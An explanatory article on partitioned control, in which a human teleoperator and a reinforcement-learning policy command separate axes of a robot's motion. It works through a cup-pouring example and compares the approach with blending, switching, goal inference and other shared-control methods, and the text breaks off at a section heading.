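# Partitioned control: sharing a robot's action space between a human teleoperator and a reinforcement-learning policy

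## What is partitioned control?

In partitioned control, a person steers some axes of a robot's motion while a learned controller steers the others. An axis is one independent component of the motion, such as speed along a line or the rotation of a wrist. The person and the controller never command the same axis.

*Imagining In-distribution States* (Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with what has become the usual example. A woman called Sally has an assistive robot arm at home and has watched it carry cups of coffee and tea many times. One day she wants to water her flowers, which the arm has no program for. She has it carry a cup of water over the flower bed, and she turns its wrist herself as it moves so that the water pours out along the way. This works as long as the arm keeps moving the way she has always seen it move.

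The arm may start to move erratically once the wrist is turned. *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2023) gives an earlier version of this example with a simpler failure. There, the arm has learned in training to halt whenever it spills and wait until the cup is upright again, so it stops over one flower, which gets all the water.

That 2023 paper, a short contribution to a symposium on AI and human-robot interaction, introduced the term. The 2024 paper, presented at the robotics conference RO-MAN, repeated the definition and tested the idea with people. Both come from Tufts University, and as of May 2026 the publication list of their first author, Sheidlower, included no other papers on the subject. So the term is not widely used, but the practice is older and much more common. In humanoid teleoperation, for instance, a person often moves the robot's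 arms while a learned controller keeps the legs balanced. The engineers who build such systems use other names for it.

### Teleoperation and reinforcement learning

Sally's half of the job is teleoperation, which means operating a machine from a distance, in her case with a hand control. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), people sat next to an assistive robot arm, as if it were mounted on their wheelchair, and guided it through eating tasks. In the direct version, their joystick inputs mapped onto the six components of the robot hand's motion: three speeds in space and three rotations. Managing all six at once is much harder than turning one wrist. Sheidlower and colleagues point out that a complex robot has many such components and gives the operator limited feedback.

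The arm's half comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online tutorial, defines the standard terms. The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For Sally's arm, that means the arm's joint angles and speeds, the cup's position, and how far the cup tilts. A robot's sensors capture only part of the state, called the *observation*, but the usual notation is *s* for both. An *action* is a command to the robot, normally a list with one number per axis, and the *action space* is the set of all commands the robot can receive. The *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that turns a state into an action. After each action comes a *reward*, a number that scores how things are going. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a *rollout*, which is one run from start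 to finish.

The designer uses the reward to specify how the robot should behave. For the cup-carrying policy, Sheidlower and colleagues gave a penalty for every time step before the cup reached its destination, a larger penalty for spilling, whether from too much wrist rotation or too much speed, and a large bonus for arrival. A policy that scores well carries cups quickly and keeps them level. Its rollouts contain no large wrist rotations, so someone who has watched only finished rollouts has never seen one.

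### Where a policy can be trusted

A policy is reliable mainly in states like those it encountered in training, since trial and error can only correct mistakes that occur. The policy's own actions largely determine which states it encounters, and as it improves, it spends more and more of its practice on routes that already work. In an extreme case from drone racing, policies trained on a single track had in effect memorised one flight path, according to *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026).

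*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested how well a policy copes with states that another policy has reached. In simulation, one policy controlled a walking robot for a while, and then a second policy, trained separately on the same task, took over in the middle of a good run. On a simulated humanoid, policies trained with the algorithm PPO failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests and 81.6% of these handovers. With another algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), the figures were 0.92% and 38.0%. The second policy failed because the states were unfamiliar to it, since the first policy rarely fell when it continued from them. The failure rate also depends on the robot's body. On a four-legged robot, which is hard to tip over, SAC policies failed in only 2.7% of handovers.

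Sheidlower and colleagues used SAC for the cup policy. For a simulated example, they said they chose it because it is relatively robust in unfamiliar states. SAC still fails 38% of handovers in a relay, but a relay tests something different from Sally's case. In a relay, the new policy takes over every axis at once and then runs without interference, whereas Sally keeps one axis and continues to use it while the policy runs.

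The training method also affects the range of states a policy covers. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation of recorded demonstrations and found that reinforcement learning covered more of the workspace and more hand orientations. The resulting policy could recover from failed grasps, while the policy trained by imitation continued without correcting them. But human guidance during reinforcement learning can narrow this coverage. In *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026), operators who intervened during training showed the robot only the most direct paths, and the policy learned to assign almost no value to states away from those paths.

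More recent and more general robot policies also have some version of the problem. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started policies from the middle of a task, after something had gone slightly wrong. One policy succeeded 98.83% of the time from the normal start but only 48.00% of the time from these states, and the best of the six policies on that platform reached 64.40%. However, most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motion, and they did not learn by reinforcement learning alone. The benchmark also keeps only situations from which a reference group of policies recovered between 10% and 90% of the time, so the selection produces part of the drop.

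A state is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the states in some reference set. In Sally's case, the reference set could be the policy's training data or the rollouts she has watched, and the two are easy to confuse. A heavily tilted cup is plainly unlike anything in the rollouts she has watched, but it may well be in the training data, because a policy can learn from a penalty for spilling only if it sometimes spills during training. The arm that halts in the 2023 story is doing what its training rewarded, and the state is new only to Sally. Erratic motion would be more likely in states that are also rare in the training data.

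### The definition

Both Tufts papers start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r$ and a transition function $T$, which takes the current state and action and gives the next state. The 2023 version adds a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot already has a *base policy* $\pi^*$, which is optimal for its original task when it commands every axis.

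Partitioned control then picks out two parts of the action space: $A_U$, the actions open to the user, and $A_R$, the actions open to the robot. The condition on them is

$$A_U \cap A_R = \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

so the only action the two have in common is the zero action, the command to do nothing. If the user has the wrist, every action in $A_U$ has zeros everywhere except at the wrist, every action in $A_R$ has a zero at the wrist, and a list made up entirely of zeros fits both descriptions. Sheidlower and colleagues mention motion along the x-axis and the rotation of a particular joint as things a user might take over.

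Read strictly, the condition is slightly looser than the idea behind it. For example, a robot might move on a flat surface, with the user allowed to command motion along a diagonal and the policy allowed to command motion along x. These two sets share only zero, so they meet the condition, but the user and the policy both affect motion along x. The papers rule this out in words, by stating that the user and robot control different axes.

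At each step the robot carries out the combined action $u \circ \pi^*(s)$, where $u$ is the user's command. (In most mathematics the small circle means applying one function after another. Here it only means putting the two partial commands together.) An equivalent way to write this, which is not the notation of the Tufts papers, makes the division by axes explicit:

$$a = Su + (I - S)\,\pi(s)$$

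$S$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each axis the user controls and a 0 for each axis the policy controls, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The robot is autonomous if $S$ is all zeros and under ordinary teleoperation if $S = I$. Fractions on the diagonal would mix the user's and the policy's commands on the same axis, which is a different kind of shared control.

Take one step of Sally's watering, with made-up numbers. An action has four components: three speeds of the hand in metres per second, then the roll of the wrist in radians per second. The cup is level and the policy outputs (0.10, 0, 0, 0), meaning "move along the flower bed at ten centimetres a second and leave the wrist alone". That is the *proposed action*. Sally commands a roll of 0.5, so $u$ = (0, 0, 0, 0.5), and she has only the last axis, so the diagonal of $S$ is (0, 0, 0, 1). Then

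$$a = (0, 0, 0, 0.5) + (0.10, 0, 0, 0) = (0.10, 0, 0, 0.5)$$

which is the *executed action*. The policy did propose a roll, namely zero, and the formula threw it away.

If the controller runs ten times a second, the cup has now moved one centimetre and tilted by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees. The next observation includes this tilt, which the policy did not command. The policy might then propose (0.10, 0, 0, −0.2) to level the cup. The formula discards this correction too and applies Sally's 0.5, so the tilt keeps growing and reaches nearly 29 degrees after one second.

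The arm has kept moving along the bed so far, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will continue. The matrix divides only the policy's output. The policy still computes all four numbers from the full state, including the tilt, so when Sally turns the wrist, the three speeds she doesn't control can change too. If the policy proposed (0.02, −0.06, 0, −0.2) at the next step, the formula would pass the cup's sideways motion to the motors unchanged.

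Letting go of the control doesn't undo this either. As long as the wrist is assigned to Sally, the robot treats her zero input as a command to keep the wrist where it is. The policy can level the cup only after somebody changes $S$.

### What it is for

Partitioned control is useful when a robot has no policy for the whole task, such as watering Sally's flowers. According to the Tufts papers, no designer can foresee every task, and some tasks are hard for a user to specify even when she knows exactly what she wants. Training a new policy on the spot is usually impractical. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions before they produce anything usable (*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, 2025), and on a real robot those interactions take time, wear out the hardware and can be dangerous. Sally wants her flowers watered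 this afternoon, and she has only a limited set of policies and a way of steering the arm.

Partitioned control aims to use an old policy for a new task. Sheidlower and colleagues compare this to using a shovel as a crowbar or a crowbar as a hammer. In most research on shared control, by contrast, the robot helps the user reach a goal or improves on her commands. Sally uses her robot arm's carrying motion to water flowers, but the policy wasn't designed to help her do that. It contains no representation of flowers, and its reward penalised spilling, which she now wants to do.

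For that, Sally has to be able to predict what the arm will do. The papers assume that when a user who has watched many rollouts meets a new state, she expects the robot to do what it would do in the most similar state she has seen. Sally, for example, expects the arm to move a tilted cup the way it moves a level one. Sheidlower and colleagues write this expectation as a function $W$, which maps the robot's current state to the state the user expects next, and they judge the robot's behaviour by how close the actual next state is to the expected one. They grant that the true $W$ is unknown and that which state is "most similar" depends on the task and the person. Their algorithm, IODA, is meant to make the arm behave as the user expects.

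## How does it differ from other ways of sharing control?

A person and an automatic controller can share a robot in many ways, and the names for these arrangements overlap. The arrangements can differ in who commands each axis at each moment, whose goal the robot works towards, and whether the robot interprets the person's input or simply carries it out.

Under partitioned control, Sally controls the robot's wrist throughout and the robot carries out her input unchanged, while the policy pursues the goal it was trained for. Other ways of sharing control differ on these points, even for the same flower bed.

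| Arrangement | Who commands the wrist | What the robot works towards | What it does with Sally's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioned control | Sally | Carrying the cup | Carries it out |
| Switching | Whoever has the arm at that moment | Carrying the cup, during its turn | Carries it out, during hers |
| Blending | Both, by a weight | Its best guess at her goal | Guesses her goal from it, then mixes it in |
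| Goal inference | The robot, after reading her command | All the goals she might have | Treats it as evidence |
| Learned copilot | The robot, staying close to her command | A reward that she partly supplies | Treats it as an observation |
| Residual correction | Both, by addition | Staying within constraints | Corrects it as little as possible |
| Adjusting the policy | The policy | The original task, done her way | Treats it as an instruction |

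### Taking turns

In switching, also called traded control, one party controls the whole robot at a time. Sally presses a button, steers the entire arm, and gives it back. In the notation of the definition, the matrix $S$ switches between $I$ and all zeros. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes two common triggers for the robot's turn: a command from the user, or a prediction of her goal that passes a confidence threshold.

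One advantage of switching is that the policy also controls the wrist during its turn, so it can level a cup that Sally left tilted, although it may have to start from an unfamiliar state. But Sally wants the cup to pour while it moves. With switching, she must either control both motions herself or stop over each plant, tip the cup, and hand the arm back.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer known for his work on how people supervise machines, long ago distinguished "sharing" control, where a person and a computer control different aspects of a system at the same time, from "trading" control, where they take turns. Partitioned control fits his definition of sharing better than many methods now called shared control.

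Modal control resembles partitioned control more than ordinary switching does. A two-axis joystick can't drive all six axes of an arm at once, so many assistive arms have modes. In one mode the joystick moves the hand across the table, and in another it turns the wrist. The arm in Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment had three modes. In each mode, the user commands some of the axes and the others stay still. Partitioned control is roughly the same, except that a policy moves the other axes.

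### Mixing on the same axis

Blending combines the person's command and the robot's command on the same axis. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalised it in 2013, and the usual version is a weighted average:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,a_R$$

Here $u$ is the user's command, $a_R$ is the robot's, and $\alpha$ is the robot's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose Sally commands a roll of 0.5, the robot commands −0.2 to level the cup, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The wrist then turns at 0.15, less than a third of the speed she asked for. If the robot's correction grows with the tilt, it may reach −0.5. The two commands then cancel, and the cup stays at an angle that is neither level nor the one Sally wanted.

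Partitioned control is the case of blending in which each axis has its own weight and every weight is 0 or 1. Here, the weight is 0 for the wrist and 1 for every other axis, so no single value of $\alpha$ can produce it. If the weights in the blending formula are placed on the diagonal of $I - S$, the result is the formula for partitioned control, except that $S$ can also contain fractions.

This is true but not very informative, because the blending formula covers many methods. According to Javdani and colleagues, Dragan and Srinivasa showed that these include autonomous takeover, potential fields that push users away from obstacles, and virtual fixtures, which project their commands onto a permitted path such as a straight line.

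The practical difference is what sets the weights. In ordinary blending, the robot predicts the user's goal and takes a larger share of control as it becomes more confident. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes how the user loses authority over the robot when it is confident, and ends up fighting the assistance when it is confident about the wrong goal. Some users prefer to keep control even if the task takes longer. In partitioned control, the robot's weight on the wrist stays at zero, so Sally always controls the wrist, but the robot can't help her with it.

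Javdani and colleagues also raise Peter Trautman's objection that blending combines two decisions without checking the result. If Sally steers left around a flowerpot and the robot steers right, the average may go straight into it. Weights of 0 and 1 prevent this accident because no axis gets an average, but the objection still applies. The policy chose its speed along the bed as part of an action that kept the wrist level, Sally chose the roll, and no one evaluated the two together.

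The matrix of zeros and ones comes from earlier work in robot control. In 1981 Marc Raibert and John Craig used a diagonal selection matrix in hybrid position/force control, where the controller regulates position along some axes and contact force along the others. A robot wiping a window, for example, has to press on the glass with a steady force while following a path across it. Both sets of axes belong to one controller with one task, whereas in Sally's case a person controls half of the motion and the policy controlling the other half has no representation of that person's aim.

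### Working out what the person wants

In shared autonomy, the robot treats the person's input as evidence of their goal and helps them reach it. The simplest systems predict one goal and then assist with it. In a cluttered scene, the prediction may come too late to help much. When Javdani and colleagues had people feed themselves with a robot arm, a predict-then-act system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and it assisted only 31% of the time.

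Their alternative starts to help before it knows the user's goal. It models the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which part of the state, here the user's goal, is hidden from the robot. The system has a list of possible goals and a model of how a person would steer towards each. Every joystick input makes some goals more probable and others less. The robot then picks the action that does best on average over the list.

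Solving such a problem exactly is intractable with continuous motion, so the method uses an approximation that *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) had already applied to shared autonomy. The approximation scores each action $a$ by a weighted sum:

$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

In this formula, $b(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$, and $Q_g$ is the cost that would remain if the robot took action $a$ in state $x$ and then pursued $g$ as well as possible. The robot takes the action with the lowest total. It acts as though it will learn the true goal right after this step, so it has no reason to make test movements against the user's wishes to see how she reacts. In the feeding task, the robot could turn the fork to a useful angle and approach several bites of food at once. People finished faster and used the joystick less than with the predict-then-act system,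 and they preferred the new method for feeding. For a simpler grasping task, they showed no significant preference.

The method depends on its list of goals. Suppose the list for Sally's arm had three: set the cup on the table, bring it to her mouth, and empty it in the sink. When she tilts the cup over the flower bed, the method rates the sink as a more probable goal, and the arm may start to carry the water away from the flowers. A designer could add watering the flowers to the list, but partitioned control is meant for tasks that no designer has listed.

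### Learning to assist

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) dropped the list of goals. They added the user's command to the policy's observation, so the policy could learn to interpret the command just as it learned to interpret its sensor readings. The reward combined known terms, such as a penalty for tilting, with feedback from the user, who indicated success or failure at the end of each episode.

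This copilot doesn't simply take the best action, because people steer badly when a machine ignores them. It first discards every action that is too much worse than the best one:

$$Q'(\tilde s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q'(\tilde s,a^*)$$

Here $Q'$ is the predicted future reward, shifted so that the worst action scores zero; $\tilde s$ is the observation with the user's command attached; and $a^*$ is the best action. From the actions that remain, the copilot picks the one most similar to the user's command. The number $\alpha$ now measures tolerance for actions worse than the best one: only the best action is kept at $\alpha = 0$, and all actions are kept at $\alpha = 1$.

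In one study, 12 people played Lunar Lander with and without the copilot. In this game, the player lands a spacecraft using a main engine and two side thrusters. The copilot couldn't see the landing site, but with its help every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. The human-copilot teams also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, though they crashed more often.

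A second study, with four people and a real quadrotor, switched control between the pilot and the copilot, although the way they divided the work resembles partitioned control. The pilot had to land the drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. With the copilot's help, people first rotated the drone to aim the camera and then let the copilot fly it to the pad. Reddy and colleagues had set the tolerance to 1 while the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise. By their formula, pressing a key put the person's complete command into effect, including its instruction to hover or move, and releasing the key gave the copilot full control.

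If Sally's arm had a copilot of this kind, trained with a penalty for spilling, the copilot might replace a roll of 0.5 at the first step with the nearest acceptable motion, which could be no roll at all. Sally could use her feedback to teach the copilot to allow the roll, but she would then be training a new policy for watering.

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, add a correction to the user's command instead of choosing a substitute for it. The executed action is $a = a_h + a_r$, where $a_h$ comes from the human and $a_r$ is the correction, or residual. Training looks for the smallest correction that keeps a general reward above a threshold $d$:

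$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_r\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_r) \ge d$$

$J$ is the expected total of this reward, which covers outcomes that matter for any task, such as not crashing. Without the first half of the formula, the assistant could satisfy the constraint by cancelling the user's commands and staying still. Because the reward doesn't include a particular goal, the same assistant could help people either land a spacecraft or fly it to a target in the air.

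If the constraint forbids spilling, the assistant counteracts Sally's roll and keeps the cup level. If it forbids only collisions, the assistant leaves her roll unchanged. In both cases she has to move the arm along the flower bed herself, because the assistant only corrects what she does. Under partitioned control, the policy makes that motion without any command from her.

### What counts as shared control

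Lunar Lander has also been used to test partitioned control. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give the main engine to one partner and the side thrusters to the other, so neither can land alone. Their "strictly partitioned control" matches the Tufts definition, in which a person and an agent control separate axes, but they train the agent for this purpose instead of reusing an existing policy.

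The argument for a rigid division is that looser ones tend to break down. On this view, the agent in blended control becomes a safety net for the person. Where the boundary can move, people who distrust the agent, or who find it tiring to predict, take back large parts of the task until they are doing it alone. A fixed boundary prevents both outcomes. This argument is reasonable when the goal is to study teamwork, but users may object to being unable to take back an axis when the robot misbehaves.

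Simmons and colleagues describe shared control as overlapping authority and set partitioned control apart from it. Other definitions are wider. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, use the term where authority does not lie entirely with either party and the motion results from both. Their model of the robot is

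$$\dot x = f(x) + g_h(x)\,u_h + g_r(x)\,u_r$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state changes, $f$ is what the robot would do with no input, and $g_h$ and $g_r$ determine how the human's and the robot's inputs affect the motion. Nothing in the equation requires the two inputs to overlap. If $g_h$ lets the human drive only the wrist and $g_r$ lets the robot drive only the other axes, the equation describes a division by axis.

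The policy's goal makes it harder to class partitioned control as shared control. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues have both parties reduce a common cost, Javdani and colleagues describe a user and a system that control one robot to achieve the user's goal, and Oh and colleagues say shared control involves inferring what the human intends. Sally's carrying policy does none of these things. Partitioned control is shared control if the term covers any arrangement in which a person and an automatic controller both shape the motion during a task, but Sally's arrangement doesn't qualify if the robot must also be trying to help.

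### Adjusting the policy instead of taking an axis

In online behaviour modification, a person leaves every axis to the policy but changes how the policy behaves, for example by moving a speed slider while the robot completes its task on its own. *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024), from the same Tufts group as partitioned control, describes this method.

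The ACORD algorithm trains the policy to respond to the sliders. Each slider has a value between 0 and 1, which the policy receives as part of its observation. A second network estimates the slider's value from the robot's behaviour, and the policy earns reward when the estimate is accurate. This encourages behaviour in which a user can see the effect of each setting. The policy loses reward if it fails or stops making progress. During training, the sliders jump to random values about twice per run, so the policy learns to handle changes mid-task.

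The group tested ACORD with 23 people, who had a robot arm paint along the outlines of a house and a heart. In one condition, participants picked one of six fixed styles and the robot painted by itself. In another, they used ACORD's two sliders for the height and angle of the brush. The third condition, which the study calls shared autonomy, was close to partitioned control. The policy moved the brush across the paper while the participant steered its height and pitch with a hand controller. But the robot also inferred which of the six styles the participant wanted and blended in help on those two axes, with a weight of 0.5.

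| | Fixed style | ACORD | Shared autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they had control | 30% | 82% | 73% |
| Evidence that people preferred it to a fixed style (Bayes factor) | – | 17.16 | 2.11 |

A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. A value of 17 is strong evidence for a difference, and a value of 2 is hardly any. The difference in felt control between ACORD and shared autonomy had a factor of only 2. The fixed styles reproduced the outline's shape most consistently. ACORD did better than shared autonomy overall, with a factor of 11.67, but this advantage came from the heart outline, and shared autonomy did better on the house.

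Part of ACORD's advantage may come from how it handles the axes the user isn't thinking about. Its sliders refer to the brush tip, and when a participant changed the angle, the policy moved the arm to keep the tip on the paper. In the other condition, participants steered the robot's hand, which some called mentally demanding or too sensitive. But that condition also used a hand controller instead of sliders, so the study can't separate the effect of the device from the effect of how the axes were handled.

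It is also an easier case than Sally's, because the painting policy produced only sideways motion across the paper and never output a height or pitch for the user to replace. Direct control let some participants make polka dots, which nobody had planned. They lifted the brush as far as they could and let go, and the assistance dropped it back onto the paper.

ACORD's designer must know in advance which features people will want to change, and the real arm required about three hours of fine-tuning after simulation. With ACORD, Sally would need a tilt slider on a policy that doesn't count spilling as failure.

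Two other methods steer a policy without retraining it. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) run a trained policy many times and record the activity of every unit in its neural network, along with features of the motion such as speed and turning rate. For each feature, they find the unit whose activity has the frequency pattern most similar to that feature's. A person can then steer by forcing that unit to a chosen value. In simulation, they used this method to make a two-legged robot crouch and do a backflip, although it had only learned to move forward. In a driving task, the success rate in unfamiliar traffic reached 95% when a person steered this way.

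In principle, Sally could use this method to turn the wrist, and because the change happens inside the network, the policy would compute the other axes with that change in place. But the method learns from normal runs, in which the carrying policy hardly turns the wrist, so it may find no unit worth forcing.

*Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) uses a humanoid policy that takes a command of 256 numbers and outputs target positions for 29 joints. The command has no obvious meaning to a person, so the method starts from a desired change in the joints. It then uses the policy's Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to each input, to calculate the small change in the command that would come closest to producing the desired change. The policy generates the whole motion from the new command.

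Partitioned control also overrides the policy's output directly, so the comparison with direct changes to the joints is relevant to it. In one task the robot had to lift a shutter and walk through. When a search added changes straight to the joint commands, the robot ended up crawling through on its torso. A search that varied the 256 numbers directly never lifted the shutter. The new method, which combines the two, got the robot through on its feet. Over ten repetitions of each humanoid task, it completed more than a search in either space alone. An automated search steered the robot in simulation, making many attempts at each step, so the result doesn't show that a person could do the same live. But it suggests that a policy coordinates the body better when a change meant for the joints enters through its input.

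### Does the arrangement matter to the user?

*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared switching with adjustments to a planned route. Participants wore a headset and guided a simulated telepresence robot, essentially a camera on wheels, through a forest with pools of toxic waste. The robot could find its way but couldn't detect the pools, and every control input took effect one second late.

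With switching, a participant took over the steering directly. In the shared-control condition, the participant used the joystick to mark a line up to five metres to the left or right, and the robot planned a new path that favoured that line. The robot's controller did all the steering. An earlier version of the system dropped the user's influence as soon as the input stopped, and people complained of "fighting against the robot". The new version therefore kept the adjustment in the plan for longer.

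| | Shared control | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: workload score | 48.5 | 50.9 |
| First experiment: completion time | 283 s | 287 s |
| Second experiment: workload score | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Second experiment: completion time | 324 s | 335 s |

Each experiment had a final sample of 20 participants. In the second, they also had to spot animals along the way, which should have favoured the arrangement that needed less attention. Neither these differences nor the difference in exposure to the waste was significant. Switching was preferred by 11 of the 20 participants in the first experiment and 10 of the 20 in the second. Most of the Bayes factors gave moderate or strong support for no difference, so the null result is not just due to a lack of data.

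Neither condition used partitioned control, and following a forest path is less demanding than pouring water while an arm moves. Kalliokoski and colleagues suggest that both methods may simply have let people navigate well enough. Taking turns works when the robot and the person can steer one after the other, but Sally has to pour while the arm is moving.

### A joystick on a walking robot

When a person pushes a joystick forward to make a legged robot walk faster, the person sets the speed and the policy moves the legs. This resembles partitioned control, with speed as the person's axis.

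Partitioned control differs from instructing a policy because the robot discards the policy's output on the axes the person controls. The humanoid policy that Swaminathan and colleagues steer outputs 29 joint positions fifty times a second, and forward speed is not among them. A joystick that sets the speed of a policy like this gives it an instruction. The policy receives the requested speed as input and still commands every joint, so the robot discards none of its output. The policy can fall short of that speed if doing so keeps the robot upright.

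In the simulated walker that Sheidlower and colleagues used to test ACORD, one setting controls speed and another controls the angle of the body. Training determined the speed setting's range. When the settings were varied, the walker avoided crashing about 94% of the time. A user who could fix the speed of one knee would not have this protection against crashing.

Whether a system counts as partitioned control depends on how its action space is defined. A wheeled robot like the one in the telepresence study takes two commands, forward speed and turning rate. If a person set the first and a policy set the second, that would be partitioned control, even though lower-level motor controllers would still convert both commands into wheel motion. In the study itself, the person's speed lever set only a maximum, and the robot's controller could choose any speed below it, so the two shared control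 of speed.

A motor controller also has to carry out Sally's wrist roll of 0.5, so whether someone holds an axis depends on which controller's action space we mean. A legged robot might have a navigation policy that outputs a speed and a direction, and a walking policy that turns these into joint motion. A person who takes over the speed holds an axis of the navigation policy and gives an instruction to the walking policy. The walking policy has been trained with many speeds, but the navigation policy may have been trained only with speeds it output itself.

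## Which axes should the person control?

Sally controlled the wrist because tilting the cup pours it. Most tasks don't divide so neatly. Dividing a robot's axes between a person and a policy means weighing which axes express the person's intention, which are tedious or hard to steer by hand, which the task leaves free, and how many the input device can command at once. These criteria often favour different axes. The axes available to choose from also depend on the coordinates used to describe the robot's motion.

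### One arm, two sets of axes

For example, a robot arm that moves flat on a tabletop might have two 1-metre links, with one joint at the base and an elbow between the links. A command to this arm has two axes, which can be either the speeds of the two joints or the speeds of the hand along x and y.

The arm's Jacobian converts joint speeds into hand speeds. With the base joint at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the first link lies along x, the second points along y, and

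$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot x\\ \dot y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\dot q_1\\ \dot q_2\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\dot q_1$ is the speed of the base joint and $\dot q_2$ that of the elbow. Each column gives the effect of one joint. Turning the base joint alone at 0.1 radians per second moves the hand at −0.1 m/s in x and 0.1 m/s in y, so one joint axis produces motion on both hand axes.

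Conversely, a command along one axis can move both joints. Suppose the user controls y and commands 0.1 m/s, with no motion in x. The bottom row requires the base joint to turn at 0.1 rad/s. That alone would move the hand backwards in x, so the elbow has to turn at −0.1 rad/s to cancel it.

Now suppose a policy controls x and outputs joint speeds. At one step, those speeds are 0.1 for the base joint and 0 for the elbow. The system converts them to hand speeds, (−0.1, 0.1), and replaces the y component with the user's command, which is zero. The result, (−0.1, 0), converts back to joint speeds of 0 for the base joint and 0.1 for the elbow. The arm therefore turns only the elbow, although the policy's output was to turn only the base joint.

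In terms of the selection matrix $S$, a division that is diagonal in hand coordinates becomes $J^{-1}SJ$ in joint coordinates, where $J$ is the Jacobian. For this arm, with the user on y,

$$J^{-1}SJ=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which is not diagonal. A clean partition of the hand's motion is a mixture at the joints.

These numbers hold only for one pose. If the user keeps pushing the hand along y while x stays at 1 metre, the arm straightens until it is fully extended at about y = 1.73 metres. The hand can then move only at right angles to the arm, so any motion in x also causes some motion in y. The policy is still assigned x, but it can no longer move the hand along x alone. Just before full extension, it can do so only with very fast joint motion.

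### Axes that suit a person

The type of axis the person controls can matter more than the number of axes, so giving her as few as possible is not always best. In *Comparing Alternate Modes of Teleoperation for Constrained Tasks* (2019), 21 people reached for targets under 17 control conditions, and in some cases they did worse with a few joint axes than with a larger number of hand axes. A person thinks about where the hand should go, so with joint axes she has to work out which joint movements will take it there.

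Hand axes can stay fixed to the robot's base or turn with its gripper. In *Point and Go*, a paper on wheelchair-mounted arms, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that in the usual rotation mode, the same push on the joystick can produce a different motion once the gripper has turned by 90°. But they also cite trials with an older arm, the Manus, in which people were 18% slower with every axis tied to the gripper than with the axes tied to the base.

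Their own system mixes the two. Up and down stay vertical, "forward" runs horizontally in whatever direction the gripper points, and a sideways tilt of the joystick sweeps the gripper left or right. For rotation, one axis always stays horizontal. Eleven non-disabled people tested the rotation axes by aiming a laser pointer in the robot's hand at coloured circles. They took 10.06 seconds on average with the usual axes and 5.93 seconds with the new ones. The joystick set the speed of rotation in both cases, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the coordinates. On three kitchen tasks, the complete system cut the average time from 111.9 to 76.8 seconds, though it also changed how the joystick worked in rotation mode.

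No policy moved the remaining axes in these tests. If one did, axes like these would couple the person's commands to the policy's in a new way. Suppose the person controls the sweep and the policy controls "forward". Their commands never overlap, but every sweep changes which way the policy's axis points. That might suit someone who wants to steer while the robot drives, but a policy that learned to carry cups to a fixed place would miss that place.

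### Coupling that no choice of coordinates removes

Sally's wrist is coupled to the rest of the job in several ways. Suppose the lip of the cup is 10 centimetres from the wrist's roll axis. When she rolls the wrist at 0.5 radians per second, the lip moves at 5 centimetres per second, half the speed at which the arm travels along the flower bed. Where the water lands therefore depends on the roll as well as the hand's position. A designer could define the roll about the lip instead, so that the lip stays put while the cup tilts. But then the hand has to move whenever Sally tilts the cup, and the policy controls the hand's position.

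The axes also affect each other mechanically, because when one part of an arm accelerates, it pushes on the parts that hold it. The motor controllers of a heavy, slow arm can mostly compensate for this, but a legged robot may have to shift its weight. If the robot is carrying a cup of water, the water sloshes whether the person or the policy caused the acceleration.

The task itself also links Sally's axes to the policy's. How much water a plant gets depends on the flow from the cup divided by the arm's speed. If Sally holds a tilt that pours 20 millilitres a second while the policy moves the arm at 10 centimetres a second, each centimetre of soil gets 2 millilitres. If the policy slows to 2 centimetres a second, each centimetre gets 10 millilitres, even though Sally has changed nothing. Simmons and colleagues deliberately made a task depend on both partners by splitting the engines of a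 lunar lander so that neither could land it alone.

A partition should therefore leave the person with couplings she can see and correct. When Sally sees the arm slow down, she can tip the cup back a little. It would be harder for her to correct a coupling that reversed direction as the arm changed pose.

### How many axes the device can reach

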